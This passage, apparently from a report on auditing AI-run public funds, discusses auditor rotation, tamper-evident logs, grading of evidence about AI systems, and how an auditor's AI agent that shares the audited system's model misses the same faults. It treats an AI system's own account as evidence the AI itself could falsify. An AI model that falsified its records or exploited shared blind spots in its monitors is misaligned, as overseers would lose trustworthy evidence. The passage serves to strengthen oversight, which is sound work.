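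A continuous presence lets evaluators follow changes, investigate surprises and check later whether a repair still works. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, the company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information from the evaluators' quarterly public reports, but the evaluators would control the rest and state whether the missing parts affected their conclusions. The company would publish a response, for which a named senior employee would be responsible. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. In Peru, by contrast, an audit often ended when the Contraloría delivered its report.

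Auditors who spend years in the same office may become too familiar with the people they audit. They depend on the staff for explanations, may befriend them and may hope to work there one day. They also get used to oddities that a newcomer would question. To limit this, the nuclear regulator normally moves resident inspectors within seven years. Plant staff are also not allowed to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to, so a resident can still make surprise visits.

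Moving auditors too often wastes what they have learned, as the 18 firms at Punjab National Bank illustrate. If an auditor needs six months to understand a fund's systems, that takes up half of a one-year term but only a sixth of a three-year term. A team of six could replace two people each year and always keep four who knew the systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect companies' secrets. Barring auditors from joining the fund or its AI supplier for some time after they leave would also give them less reason to please either one.

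### Who audits the continuous audit

Auditors can also weaken their own checks. If the example fund's auditors raised a threshold the day after managers complained about it, parliament would want to know what the managers had asked for.

In 2004, Michael Alles, Alexander Kogan and Miklos Vasarhelyi proposed a "black box" log for this purpose. An outside party would control a read-only record of the auditors' actions, including their dealings with management and their choice of tests. Others could search the log and check the audit while it was under way. The proposal followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, in which Arthur Andersen destroyed documents about its client Enron.

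For an AI-run fund, a log could record every change to an automated check and every exception the auditors dismissed, with the name of the person responsible and the reason. Another public body, such as a different country's audit office, could hold the log. Public audit offices already sometimes review one another's work.

Digital fingerprints can reveal later changes to a log. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. If the auditors send the latest fingerprint to an outside witness every evening, the witness can tell if anyone later rewrites that day's entries.

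Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, grade evidence about AI systems by who could falsify it without detection:

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | The AI system |
| 1 | Logs that the supplier controls | The supplier |
| 2 | Logs with fingerprints that an outside witness holds | Anyone who can insert false entries before the fingerprint |
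| 3 | Records from protected hardware that can prove which software ran | Nobody, provided the hardware is secure |

A genuine record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a check of 3,413 public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit. Their fingerprints were correct but might have covered only the first part of each file. A perfectly protected copy of Punjab National Bank's internal software would have contained none of the disputed guarantees. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

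### When the auditor uses the manager's model

To estimate how much an auditor's AI agent loses by sharing the AI manager's model, Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a method that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Suppose the AI manager and the auditor's agent each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The chance that both miss a fault is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

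If an AI manager and its auditor each miss 10 percent of faults and their errors are independent, 1 percent of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent get past both. With a correlation of 1, the figure is 10 percent, so the auditor catches nothing that the manager missed.

More copies of the same agent help only up to a point. Suppose a flaw in the model makes every copy miss the same 5 percent of faults, and each copy misses 10 percent of the remaining faults by chance. One copy would miss 14.5 percent of all faults and two together would miss 6 percent, but ten would still miss 5 percent. Two agents built on unrelated models, each missing 14.5 percent independently, would together miss only 2.1 percent.

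Truly unrelated models may be hard to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. The formula used earlier for correlated bets gives an average correlation of about 0.44. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed together much more often than expected by chance. Some cases are difficult, so even a human reviewer may miss the same ones as the software.

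In one calculation, an ordinary internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent and the supplier's logs, would find only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is not a measurement of real audits. It depends on assumed values, including that 90 percent of the faults the second agent misses are missed for a reason it shares with the first agent.

Besides using another supplier's model, the fund's auditors could reduce the overlap by checking numerical limits with ordinary code and having a person redo the most important tests. They would also need separate data, because a different model would make the same mistake if it read the same outdated share count.

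Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade auditors from 0 to 3 on who controls them and on how much technology they share with the system they audit. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A public audit office that parliament appoints and pays could score 3 for who controls it and 2 for its logs. But if the office relied on an agent that used the AI manager's model and tools, it would score 0 for shared technology, and the audit's overall grade would be 0.
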